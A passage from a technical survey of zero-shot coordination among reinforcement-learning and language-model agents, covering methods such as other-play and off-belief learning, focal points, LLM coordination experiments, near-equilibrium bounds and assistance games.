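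Most experiments run a weaker test, checking only whether one program's runs with different random seeds are compatible. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked whether this is misleading. They trained agents to play a cooperative card game called Yokai, using 22 versions of other-play with different network types and training settings, and ran each version eight times. They dropped half the versions because the agents played too poorly. In the rest, agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. This suggests that differences in such settings do little harm to compatibility, but the study covers only one game and one method, and independent teams might also interpret the method differently.

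### Training every run towards the same policy

If every training run ended at the same joint policy, agents from different runs would coordinate as well as agents from the same run. Off-belief learning (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) aims for this without a list of symmetries. The agent interprets all past actions as if a fixed policy, usually a random one, had chosen them, but it plans as if everyone will act well from now on. A hint that a card is green then tells the agent only that the card is green, because a random partner's choice of hint conveys nothing more.

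Hu and colleagues prove that the method has a unique result in turn-based games. The starting policy fixes every belief about the past, so the value of an action depends only on later play, and one can work backwards from the last move. Near-ties between actions do no harm, because actions of nearly equal value receive nearly equal probabilities. However, the unique result need not be an equilibrium. In Hanabi, the method scored 20.92 without any conventions. Designers can repeat the method in levels, with the policy at each level interpreting past actions as if the policy one level below had chosen them.

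In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) add a bonus for randomness to independent PPO (proximal policy optimisation), in which each agent improves its own policy in small steps. The bonus grows with the policy's entropy, a measure of how random it is. They prove that with a large enough bonus, an idealised version of this training leads to the same joint policy from every starting point, and that this policy respects every symmetry. After training, each agent always plays its most likely action, which removes the randomness.

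In one example, two agents earn 2 if both choose action 1 or both choose action 2, −2 if one chooses action 1 and the other action 2, and 1 if either chooses action 3. Agents trained together by self-play earn 2 with each other but average 0 with agents from other runs. With a large enough entropy bonus, all runs favour action 3, and their agents earn 1 with any partner. In Hanabi, independent PPO with an unusually large entropy bonus beat all earlier specialised methods when agents from different runs were paired.

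However, the method would fail in the lever game. Against an almost random partner, each of the nine levers earns about 0.1 and the distinct lever about 0.09, so the policy that all runs reach slightly prefers the nine. Without its randomness, that policy picks one of the nine arbitrarily and earns 0.11 with strangers. In Yokai, Forkel and colleagues found that a bonus large enough to make all runs agree produced extremely poor play.

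### Which conventions do people and agents use?

A low cross-play score indicates that conventions clash, but not which ones. *ConventionPlay* (2026) identifies conventions from a table of the scores that trained policies earn with one another. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) instead examines the gameplay itself. In Hanabi, the hints and visible cards determine the exact probability that playing a card fails if hints have only their literal meaning. The "convention gap" is this predicted failure rate minus the actual one. If 30% of plays should fail but only 5% do, the gap is 25 percentage points.

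The gap was 1.6 points for level 1 of off-belief learning, 21.7 for level 5 and 26.2 for people, based on 425 human games from an online platform. In situations where both people and agents use conventions, people were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2. Most of the remaining difference came from hints that point to a card other than the one they describe. When people played a card after a colour hint of this kind, the gap was 61 points, compared with 14 for level 5. An agent that coordinates perfectly with agents like itself could still misread such a hint from a human partner.

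Fukushima and Puphal also prevented level-5 agents from making certain plays. Blocking several high-gap situations one at a time lowered the score by a total of 0.77 points, but blocking them together lowered it by 1.84, because agents that couldn't use their usual signal partly conveyed the same meaning in other ways. Level 5 averaged 24.2 points and the human players 18.5, so a large gap does not mean better play. These players belong to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so other people may use fewer of them.

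### Adapting to a stranger during play

An agent that plays with the same partner repeatedly can learn that partner's conventions. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis et al., 2026) describes a 16-round game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 each round and sends Bob one of four letters. Bob can guess the number, which earns the team 1 point if he is right and loses 1 if he is wrong, or pass for 0. He then learns the true number. If Alice gives each number its own letter and never changes it, Bob can pass the first time he sees each of three letters and work out the fourth by elimination, which earns about 13 points.

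Ni and colleagues found that a single agent trained with a large, varied pool of partners tended not to learn such adaptive behaviour and settled on one fixed compromise. Their alternative has three steps:

1. Sort the training partners into groups that score well in cross-play with one another.
2. Train a specialist for each group.
3. During play, use a network that predicts the partner's intentions to find the most similar group, and let its specialist act.

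In the number game, the method did about as well as the single agent when the pool was small and better when it was larger. It also did better in the cooking game Overcooked. It cannot help in games like the lever game, where the agents act before they observe each other.

Benintendi and colleagues give agents a signal they can use to reach agreement during the game. Two agents must pick the same one of five cards, after seven steps in which each receives a map of where its partner is attending. Training rewards each agent for attending to the objects that its partner attends to next, and uses other-play to prevent fixed habits such as always picking the red card.

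| Method | Card game, own partner | Card game, stranger | Soup kitchen, stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 1 | about 0.2 (chance) | 104 |
| Other-play | about 0.2 | about 0.2 | 117 |
| Large entropy bonus | not above chance with strangers | about 0.2 | 125 |
| Joint attention | 0.87 | 0.82 | 132 |

The card-game result is strong, with 48 training runs per method. Removing any one of the three ingredients (other-play, the partner's attention map or the link to objects) brought cross-play back to chance. In the kitchen, the lead over the large entropy bonus is small compared with the entropy bonus's standard error of 14. The approach also assumes that strangers can read each other's attention maps, which is a shared channel, and that an object detector is available during training. Benintendi and colleagues tested it only with AI partners. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*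 (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that language-model agents that write their policies as program code achieved the best cross-play results on the wider OvercookedV2 benchmark.

### Free-riding and teams with distinct roles

Agents trained apart can fail together even when no arbitrary label is involved. Suppose a task succeeds if at least one of two agents works, but working lowers that agent's own reward. One training run may produce a worker and a free-rider. If free-riders from two different runs are paired, neither works and the task fails. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, address this by training each agent against a partner that does somewhat worse than expected. These are not pure team games, because working lowers only the worker's reward.

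Qu and colleagues illustrate the effect with two robots pushing an object towards a target 1 metre away. Both robots lose ½(a₁ + a₂ − 1)², where a₁ and a₂ are their forces, and each also loses ½aᵢ² for its own effort. Without risk aversion, each pushes with an average force of 1/3, so the object stops short. As risk aversion grows, the forces rise, and both robots do best at an average force of 0.4. Beyond that, the added loss from effort outweighs the benefit of moving the object closer to the target. They also prove that in symmetric two-player games with finitely many actions, enough risk aversion makes the players' losses from effort nearly equal at every equilibrium. In their experiments, the method coordinated more reliably with unseen partners than independent PPO did. The theorems concern uneven effort and don't address which of several identical levers strangers should pull.

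LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, came to a more favourable conclusion about independent PPO. In their task, two observers spot moving targets for two drones to catch. They compared independent PPO with a method that rotated teammates from three learning algorithms during training, then tested both with some teammates replaced by agents from a fourth. Independent PPO averaged 129 with the new teammates, about the same as the 125 it earned without them. The rotating method averaged 175.

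They conclude that independent PPO generalises because the difference between the methods was not statistically significant. But the standard deviations were 154 and 180, larger than the means, so the test could easily have missed a real advantage for rotation. Independent PPO's stable score is better evidence that it generalises, although it covers only one task and one unfamiliar algorithm. Observers and drones have distinct jobs from the start, so they probably depend less on arbitrary conventions than players in Hanabi or the lever game. They also receive different rewards, so this is not a pure team game.

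### Should coordination continue after training?

Cooperative agents are usually trained with central information and then each act on their own observations. Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Beyond Training Time, Test-Time Coordination is Essential for Cooperative MARL*, argue that this is the wrong default for a team with one operator, such as a fleet of warehouse robots. If goals or bottlenecks change in ways no robot can see, the robots cannot realign, and more training cannot supply the missing information. Lee and colleagues propose a coordinator that sees the whole team's state and gives each agent a role or subgoal every k steps. Between these signals, the agents act on their own.

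Lee and colleagues argue partly that a shared signal makes more joint behaviours possible. But such a signal cannot raise the highest J when everyone sees the state, so the coordinator can help only by supplying information that the agents lack or by choosing among equilibria. Lee and colleagues treat information as the key point. If the agents can detect a change from their own observations, a policy trained on such changes may recover without a coordinator.

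They also concede that a coordinator adds overhead, delay and a new way for the system to fail, and that acting separately is still appropriate when agents interact weakly or communication is unreliable. Their proposal excludes agents that plan for themselves, such as cars from different firms, which are a standard example of agents that meet as strangers. In the lever game, a coordinator that named a lever could raise two strangers' reward from 0.9 to 1, but only if "lever 3" meant the same lever to both.

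## Do language-model agents with a common goal coordinate?

A language model can reason about the rules of a team game before it acts, so it doesn't need thousands of rounds to discover a good joint policy. In experiments from 2026, models usually found one, but two agents often chose different ones. They coordinated reliably only when something in the game's description or in the course of play led both to the same choice.

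Researchers build language-model agents for team games in two ways. A text agent reads the rules and what it has observed, then picks its next action. A code agent writes a program before play begins, with a policy for each role, and the program plays without the model. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds on small team games. Five models (GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2) each wrote six joint policies per game, and each pairing of policies played 100 times.

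### Reasoning past a worse equilibrium

In one game, Bob has a lever that releases either a tiger or a trampoline. Alice stands above, sees which one it will release, and decides whether to jump. Bob sees only whether she jumped, then decides whether to pull the lever. They earn a small reward if she jumps and Bob releases a trampoline. If Alice never jumps and Bob never pulls, neither can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. Two standard learning methods, MAPPO and QMIX, settle on it in most runs.

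Alice can do better by jumping only when she sees the trampoline, because Bob can then infer from her jump that pulling is safe. They must both change their policies at the same time for this to work, which rarely happens through trial and error. The language models worked out this plan from the rules, and policies from different models carried it out successfully when paired.

Agents can fail to coordinate even when a game has a single best joint policy. In another game, the agents receive a reward of 1.01 if they both choose one lever, or slightly less if they both choose another lever marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher reward, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six of its runs, so the two would choose different levers if paired.

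### Focal points

The arrow is an example of what Thomas Schelling called a focal point, an option that stands out for reasons other than its payoff. Suppose two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. The game has 100 equally good deterministic equilibria, and two people choosing at random would match 1% of the time. People do much better because many of them pick 1, 50 or 100. If everyone chose at random among those three, two people would match a third of the time.

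In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave models 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The main comparison covers seven open-weight models, which answered each question 90 times with the options in varying order. The score is the chance that two randomly chosen participants give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options, so random answers score about 1.

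The models agreed with one another more than people did when simply told to pick an answer. This need not reflect any reasoning about a partner, since the instruction doesn't mention one. When told to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where people used several kinds of cue and the models favoured options that were central in some way. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to people raised their score to the human level or above. The paper also includes a bargaining game, but its players have partly opposed interests, so it is not evidence about team games.

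Labels can let agents earn more than they could safely earn without them. In a small card game that Hayler and colleagues adapted, the first player holds card 1 or card 2 and plays A, B or C. Playing B guarantees 8. Using A and C to signal the card earns 10 if both players attach the same meaning to the letters. Either code works equally well, but the models matched A with 1 and C with 2, and programs from different models averaged 9.53. In the original version of the game, the payoffs allow only the opposite code, A for 2 and C for 1. The models' habit of matching letters to numbers in order then conflicted with the best policy, and programs from different models averaged 6.48, less than the safe 8.

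### A signal without an agreed meaning

The game Cat & Dog has no such obvious code. Alice sees a cat or a dog, with equal probability, and Bob must work out which one she saw.

1. Alice can end the game for a reward of 1, turn on a light that Bob can see, leave it off, or remove the wall between them at a cost of 5.
2. Bob can stop for 0.5 or guess the animal. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10.

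A pair that agrees on what the light means earns 10. Two strangers who each pick a meaning at random agree half the time and average 0. Removing the wall earns 10 − 5 = 5 with any sensible partner, so it corresponds to the distinct lever in the lever game.

Hayler and colleagues told the models that they would play with independently written partners, and the models' reasoning mentioned the wall. The programs earned 9.75 on average when the same author wrote both halves. Programs from separate runs of one model averaged 2.41, and programs from different models averaged −0.51. Some programs used light on to mean cat, while others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and used off to mean cat. Alphabetical order is also unreliable, because cat comes before dog in English but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

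Text agents had the same problem. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that neither meaning was naturally better but chose "on" for cat because the possible reward of 10 was attractive. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant dog. Telling agents that their partner was an identical copy made things worse. Without that information, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases. With it, GPT-5.2 did so in about 5% and otherwise turned on the light, whichever animal it saw.

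More reasoning has no consistent effect on coordination. GPT-5 mini's average fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort, because longer reasoning more often led it to assume a convention that did not exist. Claude Opus 5 improved, removing the wall in none of 100 trials at low effort but in 74% at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it in only 11% even at high effort. Aharon and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120B did not coordinate better when it reasoned longer, and that it often ended a long argument by choosing the first option on a randomly ordered list.

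Agents coordinated in this game once they were given a short written rule to avoid any signal or role that they could swap for an equivalent one. With this rule, text agents from four different models earned exactly 5 in all 16 pairings, though each pairing played only five times.

The same rule lowers scores when agents have time to build a convention. In a ten-round version, two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast earned 95.8 out of 100 without the rule, because each round showed them whether a signal had worked. With the rule, they removed the wall every time and earned 50.

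### Matching is easier than dividing

Agents succeed in Cat & Dog and in Schelling's number game by thinking alike, but thinking alike can hurt them in the taxi game, where they must choose different places.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran about 53,000 one-shot games between copies of the same model. The models knew that their counterparts were copies but could not communicate with them. The study tested two hosted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, and eleven open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each two-player game had two to ten actions and ran 12 to 30 times. A score of 1 means the best joint outcome, 0 means the worst symmetric equilibrium, and −1 means the worst outcome.

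Five of the seven two-player games scored, including the prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes, have mixed motives. The other two are close to team games. Where both players gain by choosing the same action, the copies generally did well, and the best small models approached the hosted models. Where both gain by choosing different actions, several small models scored below −0.5, far worse than choosing at random.

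GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in this second game. Yet if every mismatch gives the same reward, copies that receive identical information, like taxis without labels, can do no better than randomise evenly, which scores 0. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the copies had no player number to break the tie, but they queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2. The successful copies probably used that difference, as taxis with labels could.

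Larger teams did worse. In a game that rewards two teams for splitting between the actions in similar proportions, Gemma 4 e4B scored 0.13 with two actions and −0.12 with three. Because of the cost, Sinishaw and colleagues did not test the hosted models on teams.

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that need both skills. Two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had ten steps to collect eight targets without communicating. Some targets counted only if exactly one agent chose them, and others only if both did. The researchers call the first kind "competitive", although both agents want every target collected. They ran each method for 150 episodes per setting.

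| Method | Targets to divide | Targets to take together | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
| Predict the partner, then respond | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% |
| Avoid arbitrary conventions (Hayler and colleagues) | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |

Agents that reasoned plainly often picked the same target, collided, and then revised their choices in the same way. Predicting the partner's choice raised success considerably when the agents had to divide the targets, since even an imperfect prediction can lead an agent to a different target. It lowered success when they had to meet, because each agent broke ties between equally obvious targets in its own way. Yet the predictions were over 90% accurate when the agents had to meet and about 30% accurate when they had to separate.

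Yuan and colleagues prove that two agents with the same probabilities over eight targets choose different ones at most 7/8 of the time, so such agents could finish in the minimum of four steps at most 27% of the time. But the agents had ten steps, and two agents that picked a remaining target at random would collect all eight about 98% of the time. Symmetry alone therefore doesn't explain the 40.7%. The agents also failed to randomise, even though the researchers sampled the model's answers with some randomness. Random choice would almost never work for the targets the agents had to take together.

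Theory of Scene is a set of reasoning instructions. Each agent asks whether the roles already divide the work, and whether the team must share each target, divide it or take its stages in turn. It then divides the work for the whole team and takes the part that fits its role name, Leader or Follower. The instructions tell the agent when to use the role name to break the tie. Without the question about what each target requires, success with both kinds of target fell to 18%.

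The method also raised output in a version of Overcooked, from 2.41 dishes per episode with plain reasoning to 3.67. In another benchmark, each agent earns what it harvests from a shared pool, so the agents have mixed motives. All the main comparisons use one model, so they don't show to what extent stronger models would need the instructions.

### The permuted-levers game

Repeated play can replace a label only if the agents respond differently to the same failure. In the permuted-levers game, two agents each pull one of five levers in each of ten rounds and earn 1 whenever they pull the same lever. Each agent sees the levers under its own numbering, so "lever 1" usually means a different lever to each agent. After each round, each agent sees, in its own numbering, which lever its partner pulled.

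Suppose both agents follow the rule "if you missed, copy what your partner just did". One time in five, they match in the first round and stay matched. Otherwise, each moves to the lever the other has just left, and they keep swapping forever, like two agents in the 10/7/0 game who both switch at once. If one copies and the other stays, they match from the second round on.

Claude Opus 4.5 saw this danger and wrote a tie-breaking rule: start with lever 1, then copy your partner if its number is higher than yours, and otherwise stay. With a common numbering this would work. If one agent is on lever 2 and the other on lever 4, only the agent on lever 2 moves. With private numberings, both agents can see a higher number at once:

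1. One lever, X, is lever 1 to agent 1 and lever 3 to agent 2. Another, Y, is lever 1 to agent 2 and lever 4 to agent 1.
2. In the first round, agent 1 pulls X and sees its partner on lever 4. Agent 2 pulls Y and sees its partner on lever 3. Both numbers are higher than 1, so both agents copy.
3. In the second round, agent 1 is on its lever 4 and sees its partner on lever 1. Agent 2 is on its lever 3 and also sees its partner on lever 1. Both numbers are lower, so both stay.
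4. Nothing changes after that, and the agents miss in every remaining round.

When both agents follow the rule, the swapping therefore ends, but they stay stuck on different levers. The rule works with a partner that always copies, such as the agent DeepSeek V3.2 wrote. The two swap once, then Claude's agent stays and the copier joins it in the third round.

| Agent 1 after a miss | Agent 2 after a miss | Average matches in ten rounds |
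|---|---|---|
| Copies | Copies | 2.0 |
| Copies a higher number | Copies a higher number | 2.0 |
| Copies a higher number | Copies | 8.4 |
| Tosses a coin between copying and staying | Does the same | 8.4 |
| Stays | Copies | 9.2 |

The experiments fit this calculation. Claude Opus 4.5's programs averaged 2.27 matches when both halves had the same author, and 79% of those games had no match. When Hayler and colleagues paired programs from separate Claude runs, the average was 9.18, almost exactly what a pair earns when one stays and the other copies. Claude's programs thus scored higher with programs from other runs than with their own other halves, the reverse of the usual pattern. No model's programs averaged more than 6.54 with their own other halves, although tossing coins would have earned 8.4.

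### Ordinary mistakes

Some coordination failures do not come from having to choose among equilibria. In one game, two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both are on it for more than one consecutive turn. The penalty is 1 per turn and 1,000 for a collapse. One author writes both halves of a program, so it can make one agent go first. Grok 4.1 Fast's programs did this and lost only 9. When paired with their own other half, Claude Opus 4.5's programs lost 20 or more in 62% of games, and DeepSeek V3.2's did so in 58%. One DeepSeek program chose the leader by comparing the agents' past actions alphabetically, which cannot pick a leader if both have acted alike.

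Text agents also made a mistake in Cat & Dog that would fail under any convention. Grok 4.1 Fast turned on the light whether it saw a cat or a dog, so Bob could not learn the animal from the light. A text agent decides only after it has seen the animal and can invent a new meaning for the light each time. Two copies of it averaged −0.75 over 100 games, close to the 0 expected from guessing. As a code agent, the same model had to write down what it would do for each animal, and its programs scored 10 when paired with themselves.

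### Programs that agents test before playing

Chirra and colleagues got much better results later in November 2026. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tools to run their programs and up to two hours to improve them. The goal was to do well with unfamiliar partners, but the models could test a program only against partners they had written. Each model wrote six programs per task, from differently worded instructions, and each pairing played 1,024 games.

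In one OvercookedV2 kitchen, programs from separate runs of the same model scored between 174 and 197, whereas other-play had scored 47 with unfamiliar partners. In the card game Yokai, with nine cards and imperfect memory, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 6.9 together, compared with 5.7 for people in a small sample of 25 games. Programs from different models also worked well together, especially those from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

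Several things changed at once between the two studies, so the improvement has no single explanation.

- **Testing.** Hayler and colleagues' code agents wrote each program in one attempt. Chirra and colleagues found that repeated revision was important for consistently high scores. Claude Fable 5.1 even wrote alternative partners to see whether its program could cope with them.
- **Stronger models.** Weaker models scored lower on the same tasks, but capability is not enough on its own. GPT-5.6 Sol did well here and still sent an arbitrary signal in most of its Cat & Dog trials.
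- **Longer games.** In a kitchen, an agent can watch what its partner does and change its plan. Some of the programs detected that a convention had broken down and started a new one. Cat & Dog ends after one signal and one guess.
- **Knowledge from training.** The models may have read about these benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchen layouts, however, and the programs also worked together in two newly designed kitchens.

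When Chirra and colleagues instead asked for programs that scored as high as possible with their own other half, stronger models scored higher in that setting but lost more when paired with strangers. Greater ability makes it easier for a model to find a private convention as well as to avoid one.

In Hanabi, the programs scored at most 21.1 with strangers from the same model, well below the 24.4 of independent PPO with a large entropy bonus. Written conventions helped Claude Fable 5.1's agents play with a program that follows the published conventions of human players. The agents scored 20.3 with the text of those conventions and 14.9 without it, while off-belief learning scored 5.2 with the same partner. A neural network trained by self-play, with a bonus for agreeing with GPT-6 Astra's program, reached 22.0 with that partner, more than the partner earned with a copy of itself. These partners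 stand in for people, and Chirra and colleagues do not present the scores as evidence that the agents would coordinate safely with humans.

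## What happens when interests are only nearly identical?

The theorem that the best joint policy is an equilibrium requires all agents to maximise exactly the same J. Real agents may have slightly different payoffs, disagree about probabilities or know different things about the goal. If their payoffs differ only slightly, an agreed policy remains close to an equilibrium, but differences in beliefs or information can move it further away.

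### Payoffs that differ slightly

Suppose each agent i has its own value Jᵢ, which never differs from a common function J by more than ε, whatever joint policy the agents use. J could be an official team score or the value of one particular agent. Let π* maximise J. If agent i switches alone to πᵢ, then

Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*) ≤ J(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*) + ε ≤ J(π*) + ε ≤ Jᵢ(π*) + 2ε

No agent can gain more than 2ε by changing only its own policy, so π* is a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. The same argument applies to any other joint policy, so π* also gives each agent a return within 2ε of the most it could get if it controlled every agent.

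The bound cannot be smaller in general. Suppose agent 2 can do its job in two ways, both worth 10 to the team, but its own payoff is 9.9 for one and 10.1 for the other. If the team settles on the 9.9 option, agent 2 can gain 0.2, which is 2ε, by switching. Small payoff differences don't break an equilibrium when deviating from it would greatly reduce an agent's payoff. In the 10/7/0 game, both playing A remains an exact equilibrium as long as no agent's payoffs differ from the table by more than 5.

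Slight differences in interests can still make it harder for agents to agree. Suppose agent 1 receives 10 if both play A and 9.9 if both play B, while agent 2 receives 9.9 for A and 10 for B, and a mismatch earns nothing. Either agent would lose only 0.1 by giving way, but if each insists on its favourite, both earn nothing.

Emmons and colleagues apply the 2ε bound to agents that share a policy. A local optimum among shared policies is an equilibrium of the team game, so it remains a 2ε-Nash equilibrium if each agent's real payoff differs from the common payoff by at most ε. In the taxi game with two permits, suppose Auto privately earns an extra 0.1 for driving to work. Tossing fair coins is then no longer an equilibrium, but Auto gains only 0.05 by switching to always driving to work.

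In games with many steps, the differences add up. If each agent's reward differs from the team's by at most κ at every step, its total discounted value differs from the team's by at most κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The policy with the highest team value is then a 2κ/(1 − γ)-Nash equilibrium. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 2. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the highest possible discounted total is 10.

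Guo, Li and colleagues (2024) study the problem more generally in *Markov α-Potential Games*. Their α measures how closely a single function can track every agent's gain from changing its policy alone. It is zero for a potential game, and it exists for every Markov game with finitely many states and actions. A joint policy that maximises the function that tracks these gains most closely is an α-Nash equilibrium. For nearly identical rewards, they prove that α is at most 2κ/(1 − γ)², which is 20 in the example, too large to rule anything out. The team's own value tracks every agent's gains to within 2κ/(1 − γ), so α is at most 2 in the example. In a numerical example with three agents, Guo and colleagues found that α grew much more slowly with γ than their bound.

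Learning may not get as close to an equilibrium as maximising the tracking function would. When each agent follows the gradient of its own reward, the most any agent could still gain by changing only its own policy, averaged over T rounds, has an upper bound proportional to √(C/T + n²α), where C is a constant and n is the number of agents. More training shrinks only the term C/T. With three agents and α = 0.01, the square root never falls below 0.3, and the bound multiplies it by a large constant. A joint policy that maximises the tracking function leaves each agent at most 0.01 to gain.

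### Different beliefs and different patience

As in Yildiz's example with two states, agents with the same reward function can want different things if they disagree about the world. Suppose two agents each play A or B, and both receive 1 if their actions match each other and the true state, which is also A or B. Agent 1 gives state A a probability of 0.9, and agent 2 gives it 0.1. Their expected payoffs are:

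| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 0.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.9 |

This is a Battle of the Sexes. Both playing A and both playing B are equilibria, and each agent prefers a different one. In the randomised equilibrium, each plays its favourite action 90% of the time, so they match only 18% of the time and each expects a reward of 0.09. Yet the agents always receive the same reward, and they would find no disagreement if they discussed their goals.

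Evidence can remove the conflict. Suppose both agents see the reading of a sensor that reports the state correctly with probability 0.99. If it reports B, agent 1's probability for B rises from 0.1 to about 0.92, so both agents now prefer B. If it reports A, both prefer A. The agents agree after every report as long as both believe the sensor is right more than 90% of the time.

Small disagreements about probabilities need no remedy, because the joint policy that agent 1 likes best is still nearly an equilibrium. If the agents' probabilities for any event differ by at most δ, and rewards lie between 0 and M, their values differ by at most δM. Agent 1's favorite joint policy is therefore a 2δM-Nash equilibrium. In the matching game, where M = 1, beliefs of 0.51 and 0.49 give a bound of 0.04. Theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming that agents share the same beliefs. *Zero-Sum Games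 Involving Teams Against Teams* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2022), for example, assumes that all players know one common prior distribution.

Different discount factors also made the two agents disagree when they could wait one step for a reward of 2 or take 1 at once. If the wait is fifty steps, even a small difference in discount factors is enough to do this. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, waiting is worth 2 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 1.21. For one with 0.98, it is worth about 0.73, so that agent takes the 1 at once. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and arrive forever, these two agents' discounted totals for the same joint policy can differ by as much as 50.

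A designer also cannot treat the pair as one agent of average patience. If the designer maximises the average of the two agents' values, a reward t steps away has weight (0.99ᵗ + 0.98ᵗ)/2. The ratio of each weight to the previous one starts at 0.985 and rises towards 0.99. A designer planning at the start will therefore discount rewards at later steps less steeply than they will want to when they recalculate as those steps arrive.

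### When only one agent knows the reward

In an assistance game, a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced the model under the name *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*:

1. Chance draws a starting state and a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants. Both players know the probabilities.
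2. The human sees θ and the robot does not.
3. At every step, both see the state, choose actions and see each other's choice. Both receive R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).

J averages over θ, so this is a team game with private information. The best pair of policies is an equilibrium because neither player can raise J by changing policy alone. It is also easier to compute than in a general Dec-POMDP, because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the task to a single-agent problem and show that the robot only needs to remember the state and its current beliefs about θ.

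In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. After seeing the human's choice, the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ = 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1, so a human who ignored the robot would make two staples. A robot that expects this would infer only that θ is below ½ and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's own output is worth 0.02 less, but the robot's is worth 4.1 more. In the optimal equilibrium, the human makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55).

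The game also has an equilibrium with the opposite code, in which the human makes staples to ask for paperclips. If the robot answers two staples with 90 paperclips, a human who values only paperclips (θ = 1) earns 90 by making staples and only 2 by making paperclips. The robot then interprets the human correctly, so neither gains by changing alone. But if a human who uses the natural code meets a robot that expects the opposite one, they earn 2 instead of 92.

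Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore distinguish computing the best pair of policies from solving the game in practice. The best pair is what the human and the robot could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the human saw θ, but nobody can program the human to follow a policy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raises the same objection and adds that the designer now has to specify a prior over reward functions instead of a reward function.

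### Assistants that face real people

A designer can avoid the coordination problem by fixing a model of the human and computing the robot's best response to it. This meets only half the condition for an equilibrium, because the modeled human need not be best responding to the robot. How well the robot does with a real person also depends on how accurate the model is.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses they want. They first compared models of the human with people building alone. After five minutes, the people had finished 42% of a house. Models trained only to maximise reward had finished at least 96%, models trained only to imitate recorded play 13% to 18%, and models that combined imitation with planning 40% to 44%. The researchers trained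 the final assistant with one of the combined models.

With its model partner, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the partner's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert. In this task, an assistant trained as a best response to a good model of its partner also helped real people, though not as well as a human expert did.

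Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the same approach to language-model assistants that must choose between asking a question and acting. Suppose an assistant is 70% sure what a user means, the right action is worth 10, and a wrong one is worth 0. Acting at once earns 7 on average, while asking a question that reduces the reward by 1 earns 9. But if the user can correct a mistake and doing so reduces the reward by 2, acting first earns 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4 on average.

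Their assistant estimates these quantities by simulating the user's replies. On a benchmark of household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. However, language models played the users. The assistant's internal model of the user differed from these simulated users, but probably less than it would differ from a person.

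A robot with the wrong model may leave its human partner no way to correct it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a four-block structure. Two blocks are already in place, the human adds the third, and the robot adds the fourth. If the human wants shape X, the only efficient move is to put a block at the side. If the human wants shape Y, putting it at the side or on top is equally good.

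1. The robot starts with a probability of 0.2 for X and assumes that the human acts as if alone.
2. The human wants X and puts a block at the side.
3. A human who wanted Y would do so half the time, so the robot's probability for X rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × ½) = ⅓.
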